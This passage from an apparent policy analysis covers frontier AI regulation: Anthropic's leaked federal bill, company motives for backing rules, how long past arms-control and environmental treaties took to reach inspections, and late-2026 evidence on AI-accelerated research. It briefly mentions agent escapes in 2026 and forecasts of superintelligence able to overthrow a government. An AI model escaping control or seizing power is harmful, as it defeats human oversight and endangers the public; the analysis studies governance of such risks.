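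Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would also have overridden state rules on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety and civil rights. The overridden laws would have included California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which Amodei had listed in June as laws Anthropic supported.

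Overriding state law is common in these negotiations. A bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced their bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The question is what Congress would put in place of the state laws, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found Anthropic's version much weaker than theirs:

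- Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks.
- The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.
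- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act would still have allowed.

Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security, failed containment and automated AI research. But the draft would also make a dangerous model harder to stop, which a company that wanted only uniform rules would not need. That fits a less flattering motive, which is to get a national law that displaces stronger ones.

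Hashim explains the clauses on blocking differently, reading the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government. In June, the Commerce Department had made Anthropic cut off foreign users of its newest models. Although the clauses serve Anthropic's interests, they do not fit Sacks's accusation. A court hearing would protect OpenAI and every start-up equally, so the clauses would be a poor way to hurt competitors.

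Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had taken the damage thresholds from California law and wanted courts to act quickly without enabling abuse. He also promised to rewrite the language on state law. Mowshowitz quotes his statement at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. On 7 December, he said he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

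If that is right, the leak shows that a chief executive can be sincere while the company protects its own interests. Lawmakers deal with the company's staff more often than they read its essays.

### Writing the standards first

Nobody has yet settled how to test a frontier model, so a company that proposes a method early may see it become the default. If the company already uses that method, it has nothing to change, while its competitors have to catch up. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that, for this reason, large companies may want to put their existing practices into law. Setting the agenda was the channel of influence the experts named most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews, followed by advocacy, in 13.

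If companies have this motive, they should be expected to ask for rules they already follow. Anthropic's request for a law on embedded evaluators partly fits. In September, Amodei committed the company to admitting them and, in the same essay, called on governments to hold other developers to the same rule. The evaluators had started work by the time he outlined a law in November. His proposed speed limit does not fit. Its compulsory wait would be at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted, so Anthropic would have to slow down too.

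Influence over an early international standard is more valuable to AI companies than influence over a national one, because governments that have no testing body may adopt the international standard wholesale. Wei and colleagues note that companies have knowledge governments need, and that some of this influence is desirable. A standard written without them might be impossible to apply. The main concern is whether anyone outside the companies can later change the standard, and the leaked draft would have left that to Congress alone.

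### Keeping foreign rivals behind

International rules can restrain foreign competitors in ways no company could alone. Chip export controls limit how much compute Chinese developers can buy. Rules on security and copying could protect American models from imitation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes Chinese labs as "fast followers" that narrow the gap partly by distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

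Companies with this motive can be expected to prefer agreements that exclude their foreign rivals, or at least keep them behind. The record fits this expectation quite well. At the G7, the executives proposed a coalition without China, and in November Amodei wanted safety talks with Beijing "while also holding the line on export controls".

Amodei says he fears authoritarian power, and a person with that fear would support the same policy. The policy brings a commercial benefit whatever the motive, and it makes diplomacy harder, because Beijing has less reason to sign an agreement whose supporters also want to keep China at a disadvantage. A sharper test of motive would be whether an American company accepted Chinese inspection of its data centres in exchange for American inspection of China's, since that would serve safety but expose the company's trade secrets to the competitor it fears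 most.

### Sending the problem to a slow forum

Another strategy is for a company to agree that AI needs rules, insist that only a global agreement can set them, and continue developing AI while countries negotiate. This works because national lawmakers may hold back if they think international rules are coming. A company following this strategy would praise global talks and resist bills at home.

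Wei and colleagues reported in 2024 that many companies that backed regulation in public were much less supportive in private. Anthropic has since publicly supported state bills and asked for binding federal law, which does not match the strategy. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for his legislative proposals. Altman's proposals fit somewhat better. His international forum and the limits on superintelligence that he and Greg Brockman suggested in November could go ahead without an act of Congress, though he has not told Congress to wait for them.

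The leaked bill used the same tactic domestically. It would have replaced state laws, which legislatures can strengthen quickly, with a federal law that only Congress could strengthen. Hashim thought states were about to pass stronger laws.

Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement. Any company that hoped to delay rules has got that delay, though Trump's opposition to regulation is enough to explain it.

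### Permission to agree with competitors

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why a joint pause might break American antitrust law. A court can treat an agreement to produce less as illegal whatever its purpose. A joint pause looks like such an agreement because each company promises not to develop or release products for a time.

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, finds that the antitrust risk grows with the strength of the commitment. A company that pauses by itself is fairly safe because it has agreed to nothing. If several companies sign contracts with one auditor, who tells them when to stop, their position is more defensible than under a direct pact but still uncertain. The features that would make a pause trustworthy, such as notice to the others, verification and penalties, would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement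 existed. Arguing that a pause protects public safety might not help, because the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding.

A law, or a treaty put into national law, that required AI companies to hold back products would solve the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a legal duty is not conspiring. But antitrust law restricts such agreements because competitors that jointly hold back products can usually charge more for the ones already on sale and spend less on replacing them. A company that wanted this benefit would ask for a broad antitrust exemption and resist outside supervision.

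*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Amodei's request is more limited than a cartel would want, because he paired it with evaluators inside each company. Altman, who would also gain from an exemption, said OpenAI need not wait for one. Felstead supports a narrow safety mechanism but opposes a general exemption. The terms of any exemption Congress considers would be much better evidence of motive than the request, particularly whether they covered prices and product launches or only tests and pauses.

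### Investors, recruits and the public

A company that warns its product may be too powerful also advertises that power. Anthropic published its June report on a possible pause only days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, as Scientific American noted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, linked the two events. Outlook Business quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted people "to talk about an option they don't actually plan to take", and he called the proposal "cost-free".

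If Marcus's explanation is right, the talk should involve no sacrifice and should die down once the shares are sold. The second prediction has failed so far, since Amodei published his most demanding proposals on 30 November, after trading had begun. Postponing its next training run is also a sacrifice for Anthropic, though a delay of about six weeks falls far short of the pause Marcus doubted the company would make.

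Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news of the essay and the delay, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. The rise is compatible with investors believing that restraint would cost little, or that a careful company is a safer investment, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the shares had fallen the week before.

Amodei is unusually open about the value of reputation. He wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, so that those companies will copy those practices. In his account, the reputation benefits Anthropic and spreads good habits through the industry. The arrangement depends on the practices lasting, but in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the core pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, according to Frontier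 Voices' *Competition*.

### Requests that are hard to explain by profit

Some of what Amodei has asked for would be strange for a company that cared only about money. He wants governments to have the power to block the training and release of AI models, including Anthropic's own. He also wants to keep ordinary liability law, which lets victims sue careless companies. A firm looking for protection would ask for immunity in exchange for following the rules, a trade he explicitly rejected.

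Even Sacks said in March 2026 that ideology might explain Anthropic's position better than a wish to exclude competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site. He still considered the policy too heavy-handed.

This evidence is not conclusive, because a company can safely ask for a law it expects Congress to reject, and the leaked draft made blocking much harder than the June essay had implied. But Sacks's theory does not easily explain the exemptions and the liability, and the draft bill is hard to attribute to public spirit alone.

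### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont faced the same suspicion when it supported the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to protect the ozone layer. DuPont was the largest producer of these chemicals, which were used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and had opposed limits on them for years.

DuPont had a substitute for CFCs to sell. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that the company had about a quarter of the CFC market in the late 1970s. It had identified a leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. *Du Pont*, a critical case study by the environmental group Greenpeace, adds that the company suspended its research on alternatives after Ronald Reagan became president, because it no longer expected regulation.

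In 1986 DuPont changed its position and supported international limits on CFCs, which angered other firms in its industry alliance. It still opposed separate American action, telling Congress in 1987 that there was no crisis "that demands unilateral regulation". A national ban would have left its foreign competitors free to keep making CFCs, whereas a treaty would bind them too and create a worldwide market for substitutes.

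The second step came in March 1988, when, after scientists found larger ozone losses than expected, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported. Three weeks earlier, its chairman had said that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. That year, the head of its CFC division spoke of "a billion-pound market" for alternatives. DuPont applied for more than twenty patents on such alternatives around the time of the treaty.

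Historians disagree about how much each cause mattered. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, stress profit, since CFCs were becoming less lucrative and international rules offered a few producers new and better markets. But the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation also put pressure on DuPont. Falkner (2005) objects to the idea that governments force companies to innovate, and argues that the companies' own choices about technology helped shape the treaty. Smith (1998) is more cautious, because DuPont explained itself differently to different audiences and its actual strategy is hard to determine. Environmentalists distrusted its motives, while shareholders saw a wise long-term plan to make money.

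The comparison with AI is useful but imperfect, because DuPont could sell its customers a different chemical, while frontier developers have no safer substitute ready for their main product. A strict international limit could therefore cost them more. But the limits they propose would leave their existing models on sale, and those models would keep their value longer if nobody could release a better one.

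### What would separate the motives

A company can support regulation out of both self-interest and sincere concern, as DuPont may have done. When both motives favor the same action, observers cannot tell from the action which one was decisive. A company's motives are easiest to judge from how it responds to safety measures that burden it more than its competitors.

Some actions an AI company could take would be hard to explain by profit. It could support a limit that falls hardest on whoever is ahead, while it is ahead itself. It could keep a promised delay after a rival releases a stronger model, or continue to support equal limits after falling behind instead of asking for an exemption to catch up. It could also publish every draft law it gives to legislators, since a company that asked for the same thing in public and in private would have no reason to fear a leak.

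If a company praised international rules, then lobbied to weaken the inspectors' access or lengthen the timetable once talks became serious, that would confirm much of what Sacks and Marcus suspect. An antitrust exemption broad enough to cover prices would do the same.

AI companies have risked little by asking for strict rules while nobody expected Congress to pass them. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes a strong law more likely, although Trump could still veto it. If a bill stronger than Anthropic's own draft then comes close to passing, the company will have to decide whether to support it.

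## How long international regimes have taken to work

Even if AI companies and governments all wanted the same treaty, they would need time to negotiate it, ratify it and set up ways to check on one another. States have often taken more than ten years to do this for nuclear and chemical weapons, the ozone layer and the climate. They have occasionally finished a treaty within months, but in the best-known cases only by leaving out inspections.

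### From first talks to first checks

The table gives dates for nine well-known regimes. The time for each runs from the year when states opened talks or told a body to draft a text until inspections, compliance reviews or compulsory progress reports began.

| Regime | Start | Text agreed | In force | First checks | Years from start to checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 1955 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 1961 or 1962, inspection of a Norwegian reactor | 6 or 7 |
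| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1961 | June 1968 | March 1970 | 1972, first inspection agreement under the treaty | 11 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1992 | April 1997 | 1997, inspections | 17 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 1988, inspections | 7 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 1990, compliance committee | 5 |
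| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | Monitoring stations operate, but no inspections | Unfinished after 32 |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate | 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 2006, compliance committee | 11 |
| Paris Agreement on climate | 2011 | December 2015 | November 2016 | 2024, first progress reports due | 13 |
| High seas treaty | 2015 | June 2023 | January 2026 | First conference of the parties due by January 2027 | Unfinished after 11 |

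None of the nine treaties had working checks in under five years. Seven eventually did, after a median of eleven years. These are famous treaties, not a random sample, so the median is only a rough guide.

The starting dates are also open to argument. The IAEA, Altman's model for AI, looks fairly quick if counted from 1955, when eight governments began drafting its statute. But *Years in Review*, the agency's own chronology (Wedekind, 1997), begins with an earlier failed attempt. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons instead, and the talks had produced no agreement by the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency in 1953. The first inspection came at least fifteen years after the 1946 proposal. Wedekind dates it to 1961,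 while Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, and a later photo caption from the agency both say 1962.

Agreeing on a treaty's text usually took longer than ratifying it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about seven years to get from a UN call for negotiations to a text, and less than two more to enter into force. The INF Treaty took six years to negotiate and six months to ratify.

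Kyoto and the test ban are the exceptions, because both depended on ratification by particular countries. Kyoto needed ratifications from industrialised countries that produced 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not take effect until Russia ratified it in 2004. The test ban needs ratification by all 44 countries that had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations, and the United States and China have signed it without ratifying. A treaty on frontier AI would also need to require ratification by the United States and China, and either could then keep it out of force indefinitely.

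A treaty with such a rule can still take effect quickly. The Paris Agreement also needed countries with a large share of emissions to join, and it took effect eleven months after adoption because the United States and China joined at the same time in September 2016. However, Paris lets each country choose its own target, and the United States has since left it twice.

The first checks under a treaty may also be too weak to catch a state determined to cheat. Non-Proliferation Treaty inspectors initially concentrated on the nuclear material that states had declared. Iraq, a party to the treaty, ran a secret nuclear weapons programme that was discovered only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA adopted stronger powers to look for hidden activities in May 1997, 27 years after the treaty entered into force (Kimball 2018, *The NPT at 50*). It can use those powers only in states that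 accept them.

### Averages for larger groups of treaties

Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, studied 61 environmental treaties adopted since 1972 and in force by 1992. For each of 31 European parties, Korula averaged the years between a treaty's adoption and the date it took effect for that party. The overall average was 4.2 years, and the averages for individual parties ranged from 3.0 to 6.5.

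The communist governments of Eastern Europe averaged 4.1 years and the members of the European Community 4.3, a difference too small to mean anything. Korula had expected the communist governments to be faster, because they had no real parliaments to persuade, and suspects that rival interests inside their bureaucracies caused as much delay as debates did elsewhere. The subject of the treaty seems to have mattered more. Treaties on the atmosphere took 2.5 years on average, compared with 5.2 for those on river and sea pollution, possibly because the atmosphere got more attention from journalists, campaigners and scientists.

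The 4.2-year average includes countries that joined a treaty long after it took effect, which makes ratification look slower, but it omits treaties that had not yet taken effect, which makes ratification look faster. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, is omitted because it was still not in force in June 1992. An earlier study that Korula cites found an average of 5.8 years for 33 environmental agreements over seven decades.

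Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), an American group that campaigns on intellectual property, compiled a table of 50 treaties. It measures the time from adoption until the treaty first took effect for anyone:

| Type of treaty | Number | Median ratifications required | Mean years | Median years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 29 | 5 | 4.13 | 3.56 |
| Other subjects | 21 | 20 | 3.42 | 1.86 |

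The table says the landmine treaty took effect in 2009, but the correct year is 1999. Correcting this lowers the mean for other subjects to about 2.9 years and the median to 1.8. The mean is higher than the median because a few treaties took effect very slowly, such as the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which took almost eleven years.

The intellectual property treaties needed far fewer ratifications and still took longer, so a low threshold does not guarantee speed if governments are in no hurry. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five ratifications and has already taken longer than the median for treaties on other subjects. KEI's averages also omit treaties that never took effect, such as a 1989 agreement to protect computer chip designs, which was still not in force more than twenty years later.

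A third dataset measures oversight rather than speed. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examines 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021, using records from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. In others, states could raise concerns with each other or had to report on themselves. The strictest agreements let an independent body check compliance. States made seventeen of these in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

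The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and it counts a minor regional pact the same as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the drop from seventeen to zero is too large to be explained by the counting method. The treaties with inspections in the table mostly date from the Cold War or the years just after it, so similar treaties may take longer in the 2020s.

Wan and colleagues think states accept inspection when they trust each other at a moment of great danger. Sokov (2025) disagrees about trust, arguing in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations* that governments want verifiable treaties because they distrust each other. The INF talks support Sokov's view. They opened in 1981 and broke down during the war scare of 1983, when Moscow apparently mistook a NATO exercise for preparations to attack. They resumed in 1985, and by 1988 American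 and Soviet inspectors were working in each other's countries. This is probably the most encouraging precedent for a US-China deal that includes inspections, although the negotiators had spent two years on the subject before the talks broke down.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

A treaty can enter into force and change nothing. To test how often this happens, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues spent ten years on a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many separate studies. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties.

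In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties on trade and finance generally achieved their aims, but that treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. When Nautilus asked Poirier whether international treaties work, for its article *Do International Treaties Work?*, he replied, "Not really." Some treaties seem to have done harm. Child labour got worse in countries that had joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, perhaps because repressive governments got credit for signing and faced no penalty for breaking their promises.

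Three of the team's other findings bear on the design of an AI treaty:

- Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, went with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency did not.
- Treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to have larger effects, possibly because big conferences water down the text to satisfy everyone.
- The effects were largest around the time of signature, much smaller at ratification and absent at entry into force.

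The findings on enforcement and forum size favour a small coalition with sanctions over a UN framework without them. The finding on timing suggests that a treaty could do some good before it is legally binding. The record of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is consistent with this: the treaty has never entered into force, but North Korea was the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device between 1999 and 2024. However, a signature would not give AI companies the proof they want that their rivals have stopped too.

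The meta-analysis covered only treaties with more than two parties, so it provides little evidence about a deal between two powers. It excluded the INF Treaty, for example, under which the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. The transparency finding may not apply to such deals either. Even if publicity doesn't shame governments into treating their citizens better, seeing a rival's missiles lets a government tell whether it still needs its own.

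Treaty effects are also hard to measure. Countries tend to join treaties they already mean to obey, so their later compliance may have nothing to do with the treaty, as the political scientist Jana von Stein argued in 2005. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to her, accepts the problem but argues that a treaty can attract willing states and still keep them compliant when they are tempted to break it. The effects of security treaties are even harder to measure because success often means that a war or an arms race did not happen.

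A single treaty can do much better than the average. The Montreal Protocol has phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article on the environmental news site Earth.Org. The protocol also fits the finding about enforcement, because it restricts trade in those substances with countries that have not joined.

By contrast, the International Health Regulations took effect quickly but had disappointing results. After the SARS epidemic, 196 countries agreed to a new version in 2005, and it took effect in 2007. When COVID-19 arrived, governments had been bound by these rules for such emergencies for more than a decade, yet the regulations failed to produce an efficient response. *Navigating Hurdles*, a review of the obstacles to a pandemic treaty, attributes this failure partly to weak political commitment and limited enforcement.

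### The 1963 test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty entered into force 87 days after its final talks opened. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain free to test underground.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been arguing about a nuclear test ban since the late 1950s. The Americans and British wanted inspectors to be able to visit suspicious sites, and the Soviets refused. The talks usually collapsed on this point, according to *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty signed*, an article on History.com. The three countries seemed close to a deal in 1960, but the talks ended after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane that May.

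The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two countries came close to nuclear war, gave both leaders a reason to try again. President Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a diplomat whom the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev knew and respected, to Moscow. The talks opened on 15 July 1963, and the negotiators initialled a text ten days later. Years of discussion had already resolved most of the disagreements, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The three foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August, the US Senate consented on 24 September after almost three weeks of debate, and the treaty took effect on 10 October (Kimball and Boese, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*).

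Negotiators broke the deadlock by leaving out underground tests, which removed the need for on-site inspections, according to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. A country could detect most explosions in the air or under water from outside its rival's borders, but a small underground test could pass for an earthquake. The treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, but did little to slow the arms race. Underground testing increased afterward, according to EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*. France and China stayed out, and China exploded its first bomb a year later.

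Negotiators agreed on the easier part of a test ban, which left out underground tests, three months after the crisis talks opened. They took until 1996 to agree on a ban that covered underground tests, and that treaty is still not in force 63 years after those talks.

### The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident publicly until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. The delay left other European countries less time to protect people and food supplies.

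Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, a special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It obliges a state to warn others promptly about an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. According to the introduction to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), it took effect quickly because only three states had to consent to be bound. Three did so on the day it opened for signature, and it entered into force thirty days later, on 27 October. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

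The IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines in 1985 on reporting such accidents, so governments mainly had to turn existing advice into a duty. They also didn't have to close reactors, change designs or admit inspectors, and every country stood to gain from a warning.

The convention does not cover near misses. *Chernobyl*, a note in the Michigan Journal of International Law, recommended amending it to cover nuclear incidents as well as accidents. An AI convention with the same gap would not have covered most of the agent escapes of 2026.

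Rules for the reactors themselves took much longer. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which commits states to basic standards for nuclear power plants, came into force in October 1996, more than ten years after the explosion. It relies on countries reviewing each other's reports and has no compulsory inspections.

### What made them fast

Each treaty followed a scare that nobody could dismiss. Global regulation has not always required a catastrophe, though Axios' *Don't hold your breath for global AI rules* argued in 2023 that no potentially dangerous technology had ever been regulated globally without one happening first. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed one there, and took effect less than ten months after the UN General Assembly endorsed it. The ozone hole was alarming, but governments acted before it had caused a disaster.

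Even a catastrophe does not guarantee a quick agreement. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet the members of the World Health Organization took from December 2021 to May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they postponed the most contested part, on sharing dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them. More than 190 countries were negotiating, and the proposed duties involved money and valuable medical technology. By contrast, only three countries had to settle the text of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Many countries negotiated the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, but it imposed only a small duty and could take effect with three parties.

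Both fast treaties also drew on earlier work. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 diplomats and other specialists and reviewed ten arms control treaties. Bennett concludes that most such treaties take decades. Officials and experts work out definitions and inspection methods in advance, then wait for a crisis or a change of leadership to make agreement possible. Bennett chose the ten treaties partly for their wide ratification and good compliance, so the study cannot show how often careful preparation failed to produce a treaty. But following the advice to prepare takes few resources, and Sokov gives similar advice about talks. He says the test ban negotiators kept meeting when there was no prospect of progress, so they were ready when the politics changed.

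Some of this groundwork exists for AI. The MIRI draft contains articles that diplomats could adapt, and national institutes have begun to develop tests. But governments have never negotiated over limits on training, so they have not yet learned where they disagree. The shock may also have been too small. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to a Security Council meeting within two months, but it had not led to treaty talks by early December.

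Neither of the fast treaties created an inspection body. The test ban left countries to monitor each other with their own instruments, and the accident convention relies on each government to report its own accidents. A comparable AI agreement, perhaps a duty to warn other countries when a dangerous system escapes, could plausibly be in force within a year of a serious accident. It might give other governments time to defend their networks, but it would not stop anyone from training such a system.

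Governments sometimes hope to save time by agreeing a general framework quickly and adding strict rules later. This worked for the ozone treaties, where binding cuts followed the 1985 framework after two years. Detailed rules took longer in tobacco control. The World Health Organization's framework convention took effect in 2005, less than two years after adoption, but its first detailed protocol, on illicit trade, came into force only in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*.

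A coalition of willing countries can also agree on a treaty quickly by proceeding without the others. Wan and colleagues describe how states frustrated by vetoes in the usual UN forum began separate talks on cluster munitions in 2007. These states set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and finished on time. The treaty has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons since. The treaty may still have made cluster munitions more embarrassing to use. The same approach to frontier AI would leave out the United States and China, where most of it is built.

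### Failed talks and moving targets

The averages above are measured from an agreed text, so they omit negotiations that never produced one. States have wanted a ban on making nuclear material for weapons since the 1990s but have never begun serious talks. In 2001 an attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed after more than six years. Counting such cases would make the typical time to a working regime longer, and for some subjects there would be no end date.

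The averages may also overstate how long treaties have to take. Few of the 61 environmental treaties dealt with a danger that governments thought might kill their own citizens within a few years. Much of the delay in Korula's data comes from ministries with other priorities, which a frightened government can change in a week. The 1963 Senate debate took less than a month. Fear does less to speed up the technical work of deciding what inspectors should measure and building the equipment they need.

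AI also differs from the subjects of these treaties in ways that mostly make an international regime harder to establish. Governments owned the missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty and could order their officers to hand them over, whereas private companies own most frontier models. Missiles, reactors and CFCs also changed little during negotiations, so early definitions were still useful at the end. AI has changed much faster. If governments had opened talks on it in 2015 and taken as long to agree a text as they did for chemical weapons, they would still be negotiating, and their first drafts would predate the transformer architecture.

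## How much time is left for an agreement to matter

If talks on a frontier AI treaty opened in January 2027 and took eleven years, the median for the well-known regimes, inspectors would start work in about 2038. Some forecasters expect AI to take over its own development in 2027, while others do not expect full automation until around 2040. The later date would leave time even for a slow treaty. An agreement reached in time would also have to last, and a pause between rivals may get harder to keep over time.

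### The pace of AI in late 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined unpublished data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

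The published evidence for this is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the earlier scores for Anthropic were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A treaty would have to cover every frontier developer, so 1.4 may be the better guide for negotiators.

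METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at published models could still argue that ability had jumped once, with no lasting acceleration.

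Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the later one was about where the company's research is heading.

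Anthropic may have been slow to reach this conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the threshold. If so, nearly four months passed before Anthropic announced it. A treaty whose limits applied only once a developer declared that it had crossed such a threshold could take effect with a similar delay.

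Measuring progress is also getting harder. In January 2026, when the best model could complete software tasks that take a person five hours about half the time, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted that the best model would reach 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. By early March the estimate for a newer model was about twelve hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) admitted that her forecast already looked too cautious. But METR had so few very long tasks that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this problem was getting worse. Governments may therefore never get a clear measurement if they wait for one before negotiating.

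### Forecasts from 2027 to 2040

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios that there was a better than 60 percent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. He meant that someone could tell the model to make a better version of itself, and it would do so without help.

Kokotajlo's group expects something similar sooner. When he was defending Plan A, his median date for fully automated AI research was the end of 2028. After reading METR's assessment, he and his colleagues moved their forecast to 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the milestone as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody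 deliberately slows down.

These dates are not independent evidence, because METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the change. An error in it would affect the new forecasts too. Lifland and colleagues also wrote quickly and warned of possible mistakes in their modelling. Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed him, expects superintelligence by 2030.

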